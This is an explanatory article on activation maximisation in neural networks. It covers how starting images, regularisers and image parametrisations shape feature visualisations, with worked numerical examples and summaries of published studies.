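# Starting images and image parametrisation in feature visualisation by activation maximisation

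## How activation maximisation works

Activation maximisation is a method for studying a trained neural network in which an optimiser adjusts an input until a chosen part of the network responds as strongly as possible. If the network processes images, the result is an image. Researchers use the term "feature visualisation" for both this image and the practice of producing such images. The optimiser starts from an image, often random noise, and calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the response. It then changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the response, and repeats both steps hundreds or thousands of times.

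Activation maximisation has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the method, presents activation maximisation as the same search for a preferred stimulus, with an artificial unit in place of the cell. One could also search a collection of photographs for those that produce the strongest response. But if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph does not show whether the bird or the branch caused the response. An optimised image can help to separate the two.

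### The objective and the update rule

An image enters the network as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel. For the colour images of 227 by 227 pixels that Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, worked with, the list has 154,587 entries. Layer by layer, the network turns this list into other numbers, using weights that training has already set, and ends with a score for each class of object. Any one of these numbers, or a sum of several, can serve as the target. Write it f(x), where x is the image. The problem is then to find

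x* = arg max f(x),

and the usual way to approach a solution is gradient ascent:

x ← x + η∇f(x).

Here the gradient ∇f(x) lists the derivative of f with respect to every pixel value, and η is the step size. Backpropagation computes the gradient, as in training, but the updates change the image and leave the weights fixed. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method in this form. The rule has not changed since, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) starts from it for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

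For an image of two pixels and the target f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, the gradient is (2, −1) everywhere. A step with η = 0.1 from the image (0.2, 0.4) leads to (0.4, 0.3) and raises f from 0.5 to 1.0. Every further step adds another 0.5, because f is linear and has no maximum. Erhan and colleagues therefore searched only among images of a fixed norm ρ (the norm is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values), and rescaled the image after each step. With ρ = 1, the best image in the example is (0.89, −0.45), which is the pair of weights (2, −1) scaled to norm 1. For any unit in a network's first layer, the optimal image is likewise the unit's own filter, up to scale, and can be read directly from the weights. The method becomes useful from the second layer on, where no single set of weights describes how the unit depends on the pixels.

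### Targets

In a convolutional network, each filter slides across the image and produces one number at every position. Each number is the output of one unit, and all the outputs of one filter form a channel. The fifth convolutional layer of the network that Yosinski and colleagues studied has 256 channels of 13 by 13 positions, or 43,264 units. The target can be a single unit or a whole channel, and the choice affects how much of the image changes. In AlexNet, the 2012 network on which theirs was closely based, a unit in that layer depends on a region 163 pixels wide, according to a table in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015). When the target is a single unit, pixels outside its region have zero gradient and keep their starting values. Maximising the channel's sum lets the pattern appear anywhere, usually many times. Olah,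 Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of the images in *Feature Visualization* (2017) with channel targets. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and keep a vector of numbers for each patch. Zhu and Cangelosi treat one coordinate of the vector, aggregated over all patches, as the equivalent of a channel.

Most units first compute a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant, z = w·x + b, called the pre-activation. They then apply an activation function to z, most often the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. "Maximising the activation" can therefore mean maximising either z or the activation function's output. Erhan and colleagues say in a footnote that they mean z. The choice matters little while z is positive, but when z is negative the ReLU is flat, so the gradient of its output is zero.

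A third common target is a class score. Classifiers end with one logit per class, S_c, and a softmax that converts the logits into probabilities:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(S_k).

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the class's logit rather than its probability, P_c, because an optimiser can raise P_c by lowering the scores of the other classes. For example, if two classes both have logits of 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the second logit to −2 raises the first class's probability to 0.98 without changing its own logit. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability and got poorer images. Olah and colleagues found the same but were less sure of the reason, and suggested that the softmax may be hard to optimise through. They report that a reformulation meant to ease that difficulty did no better than the raw probabilities,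 which gives some support to Simonyan and colleagues' explanation.

An image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" tends to raise the logit for "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the impala logit may even end up higher. Maximising the probability is therefore a better way to find what distinguishes a class from similar ones, provided that some other constraint keeps the images legible.

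### Local optima and basins of attraction

Gradient ascent moves only in directions that increase the response. Suppose the image were a single number between 0 and 10, and the response had a peak of height 3 at the value 2, a valley at 5 and a peak of height 5 at the value 8. An optimiser that starts at 4 and takes small steps moves left and stops at 2. It doesn't reach the higher peak because the response would first have to decrease. An optimiser that starts at 6 reaches 8. Each peak is a local optimum, a point that no small change improves. The set of starting points that lead to a peak is its basin of attraction, which here is everything below 5 for the lower peak and everything above 5 for the higher one.

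The number of peaks a real unit has must be found by experiment. Erhan and colleagues ran each optimisation from nine random images, on small networks they had trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. To their surprise, most runs for a given unit ended at roughly the same pattern, with similar maximum values. Runs on 20-by-20-pixel patches did not agree in this way, and Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because the simpler data were easy to model. Nguyen and colleagues later wrote that different random starts often converge to similar images even in large classifiers, while the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the results as heavily dependent on the initial image. These statements conflict less than they appear to, because random images all lack large structure, so nine of them may cover only a small part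 of the space of images and miss many other peaks.

### High-frequency noise

Unconstrained gradient ascent on the input pixels of a large network usually produces noise. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which the optimiser maximises the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. The network classifies the final image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only dense, high-frequency speckle, in which brightness and colour change sharply from one pixel to the next. A smaller step size does not prevent this. Olah and colleagues tuned theirs carefully and still got noise, though after enough steps the image also showed some of the pattern that the unit detects in real photographs.

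Part of the explanation is that a network behaves almost like a linear function over short distances, so the effects of many tiny pixel changes add up. As an illustration, if each of the 154,587 derivatives in the image above had a size of 0.01, moving every pixel value by 0.01 in its favourable direction would raise the response by about 15. Each value would have moved by only one per cent of the range from 0 to 1. The favourable direction can flip from one pixel to the next, in which case the combined changes look like noise. Adversarial examples rely on the same property. An optimiser can make changes to a photograph of a school bus that are too small to notice but cause the network to label it "ostrich".

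The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. Many layers use a stride, moving the filter two or more pixels at a time. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two at a time along a row of seven pixels covers pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall under two windows and the rest under one. If all the filter's weights equal 1, the gradient of the summed output along the row is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1. This pattern comes from the uneven overlap of the windows, regardless of what the filter detects. In two dimensions it becomes a checkerboard, and every strided layer can add its own. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each window, have a similar effect because they send the gradient only to the pixel with that value. Olah and colleagues consider strides and pooling an important part of the cause but say they do not fully understand the noise.

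The optimiser has worked correctly here, since it has found images with a high response, as the objective requires. The objective has no term for resemblance to photographs, and Mahendran and Vedaldi observe that training on photographs leaves a network's behaviour on other inputs largely unspecified.

### Regularisers

The common remedy is a regulariser, which is a penalty or a repeated image operation that favours some images over others. A penalty R(x) changes the objective to f(x) − R(x). Simonyan and colleagues penalised the sum of squared pixel values, which also prevents the unlimited growth in the two-pixel example. Mahendran and Vedaldi used total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5 and the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, so speckle receives a larger penalty than a clean edge. A gradual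 ramp from 0 to 1 also has a total variation of 1. Squaring the differences leaves the edge's penalty at 1 but reduces the penalty for a ramp in five equal steps to 0.2, which shifts the optimum towards blurred transitions. Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted some blur because the unsquared version left isolated spikes in their reconstructions.

Yosinski and colleagues instead blurred the image slightly between gradient steps, which removes fine detail directly but weakens real edges as well as noise. A third kind of regulariser randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step, so a pattern builds up only if its effect survives small movements. Random shifts, or jitter, also reduce the checkerboard pattern, because the grid of strides falls on different pixels each time. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), which compares several of these regularisers, credits jitter to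 Mordvintsev and others in 2015.

Practitioners usually combine regularisers. For most of their images, Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps, and at each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Simpler methods remain in use. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, relied on total variation for two older architectures trained on 32-by-32-pixel images, and obtained recognisable aeroplane wings and deer antlers. With any regulariser, the final image reflects both the network's response and the penalty, and a stronger penalty makes it harder to tell which of them produced a given detail.

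### The image as a function of other variables

So far the optimiser has adjusted pixels. It can just as well adjust some other set of numbers θ from which a function g computes the image, x = g(θ). The function g is the parametrisation, and the only requirement is that one can differentiate it. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) presents this freedom as a general tool for visualising networks and for making art. The target becomes f(g(θ)), and by the chain rule its gradient is

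∇_θ f(g(θ)) = Jᵀ ∇f(x),

where J, the Jacobian of g, is a table of derivatives with a row for each pixel value and a column for each adjusted variable. (Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged.) A step of size η changes θ by ηJᵀ∇f(x), and therefore changes the image, to a first approximation, by

Δx ≈ η J Jᵀ ∇f(x).

When the variables are the pixels, J is the identity matrix and the update reduces to the original rule. Otherwise, the update multiplies the network's gradient by JJᵀ, which amplifies some changes to the image and damps others.

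Two pixels again illustrate the effect. Let x₁ = θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ and x₂ = θ₁ − 0.1θ₂, so that θ₁ sets the common brightness and θ₂ the contrast between the pixels. Suppose the gradient with respect to the pixels is (3, −1). Ordinary gradient ascent with η = 0.1 changes the pixels by 0.3 and −0.1, in opposite directions. In the new variables the gradient is (2, 0.4), and the same step size changes the pixels by 0.204 and 0.196, so they brighten almost equally. Every pair of pixel values can still be produced by some θ₁ and θ₂, so the peaks of f keep their positions and heights, and only the route of the ascent changes. With more than one variable, a different route can end at a different peak, which is why Olah and colleagues describe such a change of variables as stretching and shrinking the basins of attraction. Fourier coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of waves, are the best-known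 variables of this type.

Other parametrisations restrict which images can be produced. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator network that produces an image from a code of 4,096 numbers, far fewer than the 154,587 pixel values of a 227-by-227 colour image. The generator cannot produce most possible images, including most kinds of noise, so its best image may activate the target unit much less than the best image found with unrestricted pixels.

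The user thus chooses the function g and the starting value θ₀, neither of which the network determines. Together they fix the starting image g(θ₀), and the same θ₀ can give different images under different g. For example, if θ₀ is randomly drawn as (0.9, 0.1), an optimiser that works on pixels starts with a bright pixel beside a dark one. An optimiser that works on the brightness-and-contrast variables starts with pixel values of 0.91 and 0.89, a nearly uniform grey.

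## Random, blank and averaged starting images

### Nine random starts per unit

Erhan and colleagues were also the first to test how much the starting image matters. They used two kinds of network that learn without labels: a deep belief network, which learns a probability model of its inputs layer by layer, and a stacked denoising autoencoder, whose layers learn to restore randomly corrupted inputs. They trained both on 2.5 million distorted images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and again on 100,000 small patches of natural photographs.

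For each unit in the second and third layers, Erhan and colleagues drew nine starting images by sampling every pixel independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They ran gradient ascent from each image until the response stopped rising, and kept the result with the highest response. Most runs for a unit agreed, so they thought they had either been consistently lucky or found units whose response has one dominant peak. The evidence they printed for this agreement is the nine resulting images for each of a handful of third-layer units in the autoencoder.

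For a unit in a linear first layer, almost any starting image leads to nearly the same result. The gradient of the pre-activation is the filter w at every image, so after t steps of size η the starting image x₀ has become x₀ + tηw. If x₀ has norm 1 and each step adds a copy of the filter with norm 0.1, then after 100 steps the filter's contribution has norm 10 and the start is only faintly visible. If the optimiser also rescales the image after each step, as Erhan and colleagues did, the start's contribution shrinks towards zero. The one exception is a start that points exactly opposite to the filter, because a small step along w only shortens the image and rescaling restores its length.

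Sigmoid networks can inherit some of this behaviour. A sigmoid unit outputs s = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and the networks of Erhan and colleagues consisted of such units. For a second-layer unit with weights v, above a first layer with weight matrix W and outputs s, the gradient is

∇f = Wᵀ(v ∘ s ∘ (1 − s)),

where ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The factor s(1 − s) stays close to 0.25 as long as s is not near 0 or 1. The gradient then points roughly along Wᵀv wherever the optimiser starts, which may be part of the reason why the nine runs agreed.

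In a ReLU network, the corresponding factor is 1 for a positive pre-activation and 0 for a negative one, so the start determines which filters contribute to the gradient. Take an image of two pixels with norm 1 and the target h(x₁) + h(x₂), where h is the activation function. At the start (−0.6, 0.8), the sigmoid has slopes of 0.23 and 0.21, so both pixels contribute to the gradient and the ascent ends at (0.71, 0.71). The ReLU has slopes of 0 and 1 there, so the ascent moves towards (0, 1), where the response is 1. From the start (0.6, 0.8), it would have reached (0.71, 0.71) and a response of 1.41. A deep network repeats this selection at every layer, and its ReLUs can also create local optima. The agreement found in 2009 therefore need not hold for later ReLU classifiers.

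### Agreement between starts can hide invariance

Even when different random starts lead to the same image, the unit may respond to much more than that image. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with complex cells, a type of neuron in the visual cortex. A complex cell responds to stripes of a certain orientation and width almost regardless of their phase, which is the exact position of the light and dark bands.

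Suppose a cell's response to stripes of phase φ is 0.9 + 0.1 cos φ. The response never falls below 80 per cent of its maximum, so phase has little effect. But the response peaks only at φ = 0, and gradient ascent reaches that peak from every starting phase except exactly 180°. Nine random starts would produce the same striped image nine times, and a researcher could conclude that the cell requires stripes in that position. When Cadena and colleagues simulated an imperfect complex cell of this kind, four of six runs ended at the single image that drives it most strongly.

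Erhan and colleagues said that some of their units resembled complex cells, so part of the agreement they found may come from slight preferences of this sort.

### Blank images and near-grey noise

Simonyan and colleagues started from an input of all zeros rather than a random one. They had trained their network on images with the average training image subtracted, so the zero input represented that average. They added the average image back to the result for display.

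A blank start leaves no trace of itself in the final image. In the linear example, any part of x₀ at right angles to the filter stays in the image unless something removes it. A penalty λ‖x‖² shrinks what remains of the start by a factor of 1 − 2ηλ at each step. If ηλ is 0.005, this factor is 0.99, and less than one per cent of the start is left after 500 steps. With a zero start there is nothing to remove, so everything in the final image comes from the target or the regulariser. However, one start gives only one image per class. Simonyan and colleagues observed that a single image captures different aspects of the class's appearance. A reader of such an image cannot tell which of those aspects belong together.

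Many later implementations start from weak noise around mid-grey. In Lucid, an open-source library for feature visualisation, the usual parametrisation ends with a sigmoid that converts any number u into a pixel value between 0 and 1. Mid-grey is 0.5, which corresponds to u = 0, and u = 0.1 gives 0.52, so weak noise produces an almost uniform grey image. With stronger noise, some pixels might start at u = 2, which gives 0.88. The sigmoid's slope there is 0.10, compared with 0.25 at u = 0, so the first optimisation steps change those pixels less.

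Images optimised for the same target from different random starts share a recognisable style but differ in layout. For example, when Lucid optimises five images at once for the same channel of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, the images contain similar textures, but landmarks such as eyes appear in different places. A channel target lets the pattern appear anywhere, so small differences in the noise can determine where it starts to grow. Raising the noise level, for example to a standard deviation of 0.5 in the variables being optimised, makes the starting images less alike, so the results can differ more. Differences in layout make it harder to compare two targets or blend one visualisation into another. A partly shared parametrisation, in which several images have some variables in common, reduces these differences.

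### Recent evidence on variation between runs

Results can vary between runs even when the starting image is the same. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes six runs per class from the same noise image with the same settings. The six results, shown for eight classes, were similar but not identical, even though every random process had a fixed seed. The paper describes this variation as useful because each run gives another view of what the unit has learned.

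Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, also saw runs with identical seeds diverge. They attribute this to their graphics card, which computed in low precision and did not give exactly repeatable results. If an ascent begins close to the boundary between two basins of attraction, even a tiny rounding error can decide which peak it reaches.

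Bladon and Bent's main experiment varied the random seed. They used TRIBE v2, a model that predicts activity in the human cortex while a person watches a video, and chose seven visual regions as targets. For each region they ran five optimisations of 3,000 steps, maximising the region's predicted activity minus the average activity elsewhere. They judged from the 35 images that each region's type of pattern was the same for all five seeds and only its geometry changed. Images for a region that prefers faces contained eyes, noses and jaws in varying arrangements, and all five images for a region that responds to motion contained sharp streaks. The images for a region that prefers scenes were the most uniform, consisting of straight parallel lines. The differences between images for V1 and V2, the first two stages of visual processing, were no clearer than the variation between seeds, so one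 could not always tell which region an image belonged to.

Bladon and Bent used only five runs per region and judged the stability by eye. They disclose that they replaced one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face the procedure had ever produced, so the face images are weaker evidence of consistency than the others. The image with the highest response was not always the most face-like, and Bladon and Bent advise researchers to choose representative images by inspection. That may help with illustration, but it is risky for measuring variation because people are likely to pick images that match their expectations.

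One study repeated the same starting image and the other changed it. A researcher could separate the effect of the starting image from other variation between runs by making several runs from each of several starting images. If images from different starts differed no more than images from the same start, the choice of start would have had no visible effect.

### Starting from an average of photographs

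Random noise samples the possible starts blindly. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune chose them deliberately. A class such as "bell pepper" includes red and green peppers, whole and cut ones, single peppers and piles. They call each such type a facet, and suspected that ordinary activation maximisation draws fragments of several facets in different parts of one image. Their remedy was to begin each run from a blurred picture of one facet. For a class unit of CaffeNet, the procedure is as follows:

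1. Collect the roughly 1,300 training images of the class.
2. Run each image through the network and record the 4,096 outputs of the last hidden layer.
3. Compress each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. Then place the images on a plane with t-SNE, a method that puts images with similar lists close together.
4. Divide the plane into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearest of ten centres and moves the centres until the assignment settles.
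5. For each cluster, average the 15 images nearest to the centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation from each average, with total variation and jitter as regularisers.

The method produces ten images per class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune also tried starting from single photographs and from averages of 50, 100 and 200 photographs, but found that averages of 15 worked best. For a hidden unit, they replaced the class's training images with the 1,000 images from a 50,000-image validation set that activated the unit most. They then clustered these images by their activations in the unit's layer.

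Images for the bell pepper unit showed a single red pepper on white, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant or on a cutting board. Hidden units in the first two layers showed no noticeable facets. Facets became more distinct from the third layer on, beginning with small changes of pose and colour. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune picked the examples for this layer comparison by hand, so it illustrates a trend but does not measure it.

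Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune also reported better colours and layouts. Earlier methods tended to give every class a similar background, whereas the averaged starts produced blue skies and underwater scenes for classes that suited them. Objects were less likely to appear as scattered fragments. For the class "milk can", a version of the method that favours the centre of the image had drawn a can without surroundings. When the same version started from an average with a blurry brown surface, it drew a can on a table. They acknowledge that such comparisons are subjective.

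A year later, Olah and colleagues wrote that this approach had had "limited success". They made the remark in one sentence of their review of earlier work and gave no experiment to support it, so it is an informed opinion. A more specific concern is that the facets might come from the starting images.

### Whether the facets belong to the unit

To illustrate the objection, suppose an image has two variables, x₁ for the shape of the object and x₂ for the colour of the background, and the response is −(x₁ − 5)². The response does not depend on x₂, so gradient ascent changes only x₁. Starting from (0, 0.2), it ends at (5, 0.2), and starting from (0, 0.8), it ends at (5, 0.8). A viewer sees the same object on two backgrounds and may count two facets, but the backgrounds differ only because the starting images did.

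Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune took two photographs of the same class from different clusters and started runs from each photograph and from eight intermediate blends. In most cases the result belonged to one facet or the other, whereas a half-and-half blend would give a mixture if the optimiser merely sharpened its starting image. With ostriches, the runs ended either at large heads against a blue sky or at whole birds on a grassy plain. The optimiser also redrew the birds, and their number no longer matched the photograph. In another case, neither photograph determined the outcome, since starts from a stuffed pepper and from a cut pepper both led to whole peppers.

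A run can produce an image of a unit's class even when it starts from an average of other objects. Some clusters for the ostrich unit contained hardly any ostriches, because the method selected validation images only by how strongly the unit responded to them. One such cluster was mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes, yet the run that started from its average still produced ostriches. In the two hidden layers just before the class scores, many units gave nearly the same image from every start. For one unit, averages of human faces and of cars both turned into something like a turtle with goggles. For another, starts as different as a white photocopier and a truck led to a yellow dog.

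The main object in these images therefore depends heavily on the unit, but the colours and layout may come partly from the starting image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suggest that an averaged start works by biasing the optimiser towards a facet's general colour scheme, which is what would remain in the example above. One could check this by exchanging the backgrounds of two finished images and measuring the unit's response again. If the response stayed the same, the backgrounds would give no information about the unit.

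The number of facets shown is even less informative, because the user sets it. Ten clusters give ten images whether a unit has two facets or fifty, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune leave the true number open. A missing facet also doesn't prove that the unit lacks it. They suggest three explanations for the missing stuffed pepper: the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, the starting image may have been too similar to a whole pepper, or whole peppers may have a much larger basin of attraction because they are more common.

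The hidden units that gave the same image from every start can also be explained in two ways. Such a unit might respond to one feature that turtles, faces and wheels share, such as a round outline. Or it might have several facets, with one basin large enough to capture every start, much as the complex cell's slight preference for one phase captured every random start. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tried two methods that mark the pixels responsible for a response, and neither settled the question.

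### Asking for different images in the objective

Olah and colleagues get varied images without choosing the starts. They optimise several images together and add a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Their measure of difference comes from research on transferring the style of one picture to another. For each image they compute the Gram matrix G, whose entry for channels i and j is

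G_ij = Σ a_i(p) a_j(p),

where a_i(p) is the response of channel i at position p and the sum runs over all positions. An entry is large if the two channels tend to respond in the same places. The diversity term is the negative sum, over all pairs of images, of the cosine similarity of their Gram matrices, and the optimiser maximises it together with the response.

Suppose there are two channels and two positions, left and right. In image A, both channels respond with 1 on the left, so all four entries of G equal 1. In image B, the first channel responds with 1 on the left and the second with 1 on the right, so G has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The cosine similarity between the two matrices is 2/(2 × √2), or about 0.71. If the pattern in image A moves from left to right, its Gram matrix stays the same and the similarity to the original is 1. The term therefore rewards new combinations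 of features but not new layouts, which random starts already provide.

In InceptionV1, adding a diversity term changed the interpretation of several units. Without it, the image for one unit showed eyes and downward curves and looked like the top of a dog's head. With it, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so Olah and colleagues concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur. Photographs that activate the unit were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. A higher unit responded to several kinds of ball. The images for another showed cats, foxes and cars, which do not form one concept.

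A diversity term can also introduce features unrelated to the unit, such as the eyes that Olah and colleagues mention. It can also vary the images in unnatural ways. The ball images did not separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls, whereas clusters of photographs might have. The term's measure of difference can leave traces in the result, just as an averaged start can leave traces of its photographs.

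Cadena and colleagues limited this risk by controlling how much response the variation may cost. They maximised

Σ y(x_i) + α Σ log P(x_i) + λ min d(x_i, x_j),

where y is the unit's response, P is the probability of the image under a separate model of natural images, and d is the distance between two images in the activations of the layer below. All the images start as white noise. The last term depends on the closest pair, because an average can be high even when many images coincide. Six striped images with evenly spaced phases have an average phase difference of 108°. Three copies of one image and three of its opposite have the same average, but their smallest difference is 0° instead of 60°. Cadena and colleagues doubled λ repeatedly and, for each unit, kept the largest value at which the average response stayed above 90 per cent of its maximum.

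They applied this to VGG-19, a classifier with 16 convolutional layers. For all 256 units in one of its early layers, the images varied much more than those from random starts. Within the 10 per cent allowance, the smallest distance between two images grew at least twofold, and up to a hundredfold for some units. One unit responded to a dark grid at any position and angle. Another responded to a circular shape of varying size and colour, but only in the lower half of its region. Units in a network with the same architecture and random weights were much less tolerant of such changes, so VGG-19 acquired this tolerance in training. The comparison with random starts is good evidence that repeated runs from noise understate the range of images a unit responds to, at least in early layers.

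### Starting from a photograph on purpose

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used the starting image to guide the optimiser, which was free to overwrite it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) instead aims to explain the starting image, a photograph that activates a unit. Its method exaggerates whatever in the photograph causes the response, and the result is supposed to remain a recognisable version of the same scene.

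Earlier attempts to do this with ordinary networks had failed in one of two ways. Without a constraint, the optimiser filled the whole picture with hallucinated detail, as in the DeepDream images that became popular in 2015. With a constraint that kept every pixel close to its original value, it found changes that affect the network but that a person can hardly see. *Feature Accentuation* instead keeps the image close to the photograph in the activations of an early layer. It maximises

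f(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖,

where x₀ is the photograph, h gives the activations of the early layer, and τ is a random crop with some added noise. The optimiser applies the same τ to both images, averages over 16 random choices at each step, and adjusts Fourier coefficients instead of pixels.

Distance is measured inside the network because pixel distance is a poor guide to visible change. For example, two uniform grey images of 100 pixels, one at 0.4 and the other at 0.6, are a distance of 2 apart. An image with stripes that alternate between these values is only 1.41 from either of them, although to a viewer it is the odd one out. A penalty on pixel distance therefore allows faint patterns across the whole picture. The first layers of a network contain edge detectors that respond to such stripes, so a penalty on changes in their activations discourages these patterns and concentrates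 the changes on the relevant objects.

If the weight λ is very large, the photograph does not change, and if it is close to zero, the penalty has no effect. In a test with 50 photographs, the range of useful weights differed between two networks but varied little between photographs. A step size that works well when starting from noise can be too large when starting from a photograph, because the first few steps may move the image so far from the photograph that it never returns.

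An experiment with nearly 300 participants tested whether the accentuated images help people predict a unit's behaviour. For each of 50 units in InceptionV1, the experimenters chose a photograph that activates the unit strongly but does not resemble its top photograph. Participants saw an accentuated version of the chosen photograph, the top photograph, or no explanation. They then guessed which of two new images would activate the unit. Mean accuracy was 58.4 per cent with accentuation, 55.9 per cent with the top photograph and 50.3 per cent with no explanation, where guessing would give 50. *Feature Accentuation* reports a statistically significant advantage for its method (p = 0.021). However, accentuation beat the top photograph by only 2.5 percentage points, with standard errors of about 5 points, so its advantage over a well-chosen photograph is small at best.

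Optimisation that starts from a photograph can add features that the photograph did not contain. One example begins with a photograph of an iguana and maximises the class scores that the iguana suppresses most, including "school bus". The optimiser draws parts of a school bus, and an observer could wrongly infer that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. Conversely, a photograph that already shows the feature perfectly is at a local optimum, so it does not change. *Feature Accentuation* therefore combines each result with an attribution map, a separate estimate of how much each region of the original photograph contributed to the response. The map acts as a mask, so changes are visible only in regions that mattered before the optimisation began. The maps share a scale set from many photographs, because if each had its own, even the iguana's strongest region for "school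 bus" would count as important.

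## Units that are inactive at the start

If the target is the output of a ReLU, a starting image that gives the unit a negative pre-activation can prevent the optimisation from starting. Sparse autoencoder features often have this problem because they are zero on most inputs.

### Why the optimisation stalls

Consider a unit that computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 from two pixels and then applies a ReLU, h(z) = max(0, z). On the starting image (0.1, 0.2), z is −1 and the output is 0. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output is

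∇h(z) = h′(z)∇z = h′(z) × (2, −1).

The slope h′(z) is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so the gradient here is (0, 0). Every step of gradient ascent leaves the image at (0.1, 0.2).

If the optimiser maximises z instead, the gradient is (2, −1) at every image. One step with η = 0.25 leads to (0.6, −0.05), where z is 0.25 and the unit is active. Each step adds η‖∇z‖² = 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 to z. Once z is positive, z and the output have the same gradient, so maximising either one gives the same steps.

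When the objective is the unit's output, a larger step size does not help, because the gradient is zero. Momentum does not help either, because the past gradients it accumulates were also zero. A regulariser can still change the image, but the unit does not influence the change. For example, a penalty on the sum of squared pixel values shrinks (0.1, 0.2) towards (0, 0), where z is still −1. The run then ends with a blank image, which a researcher could mistake for the unit's preferred stimulus.

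Random shifts and rotations sometimes get an optimiser out of this state by chance. If, for example, one random shift in a thousand activates the unit, the chance of at least one such shift is about 92 per cent over the 2,560 steps that Olah and colleagues used for most of their images. The gradient at that step changes the image to activate the unit more strongly, so later shifts are more likely to activate it too. However, many implementations start from weak noise, which is nearly uniform grey. A shift hardly changes such an image, so the method is least likely to help in these cases.

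The ReLU has a corner at a pre-activation of exactly zero, so its slope there is undefined and software has to choose a value. Microsoft's *DML_ACTIVATION_RELU_GRAD_OPERATOR_DESC*, the reference page for one implementation, defines the gradient as the incoming gradient if the input is greater than zero, and as zero otherwise. In a network whose units have no constant term b, a blank starting image of all zeros gives every unit a pre-activation of exactly zero, so under this rule no gradient reaches the image.

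A visualisation can fail for reasons other than a ReLU blocking the gradient. According to Lucid's *Failure Modes*, a page of troubleshooting advice, the most common cause of failure with a new model is a wrong range of pixel values. Some networks take values from 0 to 1, others from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 255. A researcher can check whether the gradient is exactly zero at the first step. If it is, something has blocked it; otherwise, the failure has another cause.

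A unit can also be inactive because the image's pixel values are in the wrong range. For example, in a network trained on values from 0 to 255, a unit with z = 0.02x₁ − 0.01x₂ − 1 has z = 2.5 on the image (200, 50). If the optimiser produces only values between 0 and 1, z never rises above −0.98, so the unit is inactive on every image the optimiser can reach.

### Inactive units and dead units

An inactive unit outputs zero on the current image but may respond to other images. The unit with z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 is inactive at (0.1, 0.2), but at (0.8, 0.2) its pre-activation is 0.4 and the gradient of its output is (2, −1). Changing the starting image is therefore enough to solve the problem. A researcher with a collection of photographs can start from one that activates the unit, though the result may keep some of the photograph's colours and layout.

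A dead unit outputs zero on every input in a reference dataset, so searching that dataset for an image that activates the unit fails. *Dying ReLU and Initialization* (Lu, Shin and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter definition, under which a dead unit outputs zero for every possible input. (The initialisation in the title is that of the network's weights before training.) A unit can be dead under the first definition but not the second. For example, suppose a unit applies a ReLU to z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, and the first pixel, x₁, is never brighter than 0.5 in any photograph in the dataset. Then z never exceeds 0 and the unit is dead on that dataset, but the image (1, 0) would give z = 1. Activation maximisation can find such an image if the gradient can get past the ReLU.

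If the constant is −3 instead of −1, the highest possible pre-activation for pixel values between 0 and 1 is −1, at the image (1, 0), so the unit is dead in the stricter sense. Gradient ascent on z can still activate the unit by moving pixels outside that range. From (0.1, 0.2), three steps of size 0.25 lead to (1.6, −0.55), where z is 0.75, but this is not a valid image. If a sigmoid keeps the pixels between 0 and 1, the optimiser approaches (1, 0) and the unit remains inactive.

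An image optimised for a unit's pre-activation does not prove that the unit ever responds. A simple check is to run the finished image through the network, with pixel values in the valid range, and read the unit's output after the ReLU. If that output is zero, the image shows only which pattern raises the unit's pre-activation.

### Single positions and whole channels

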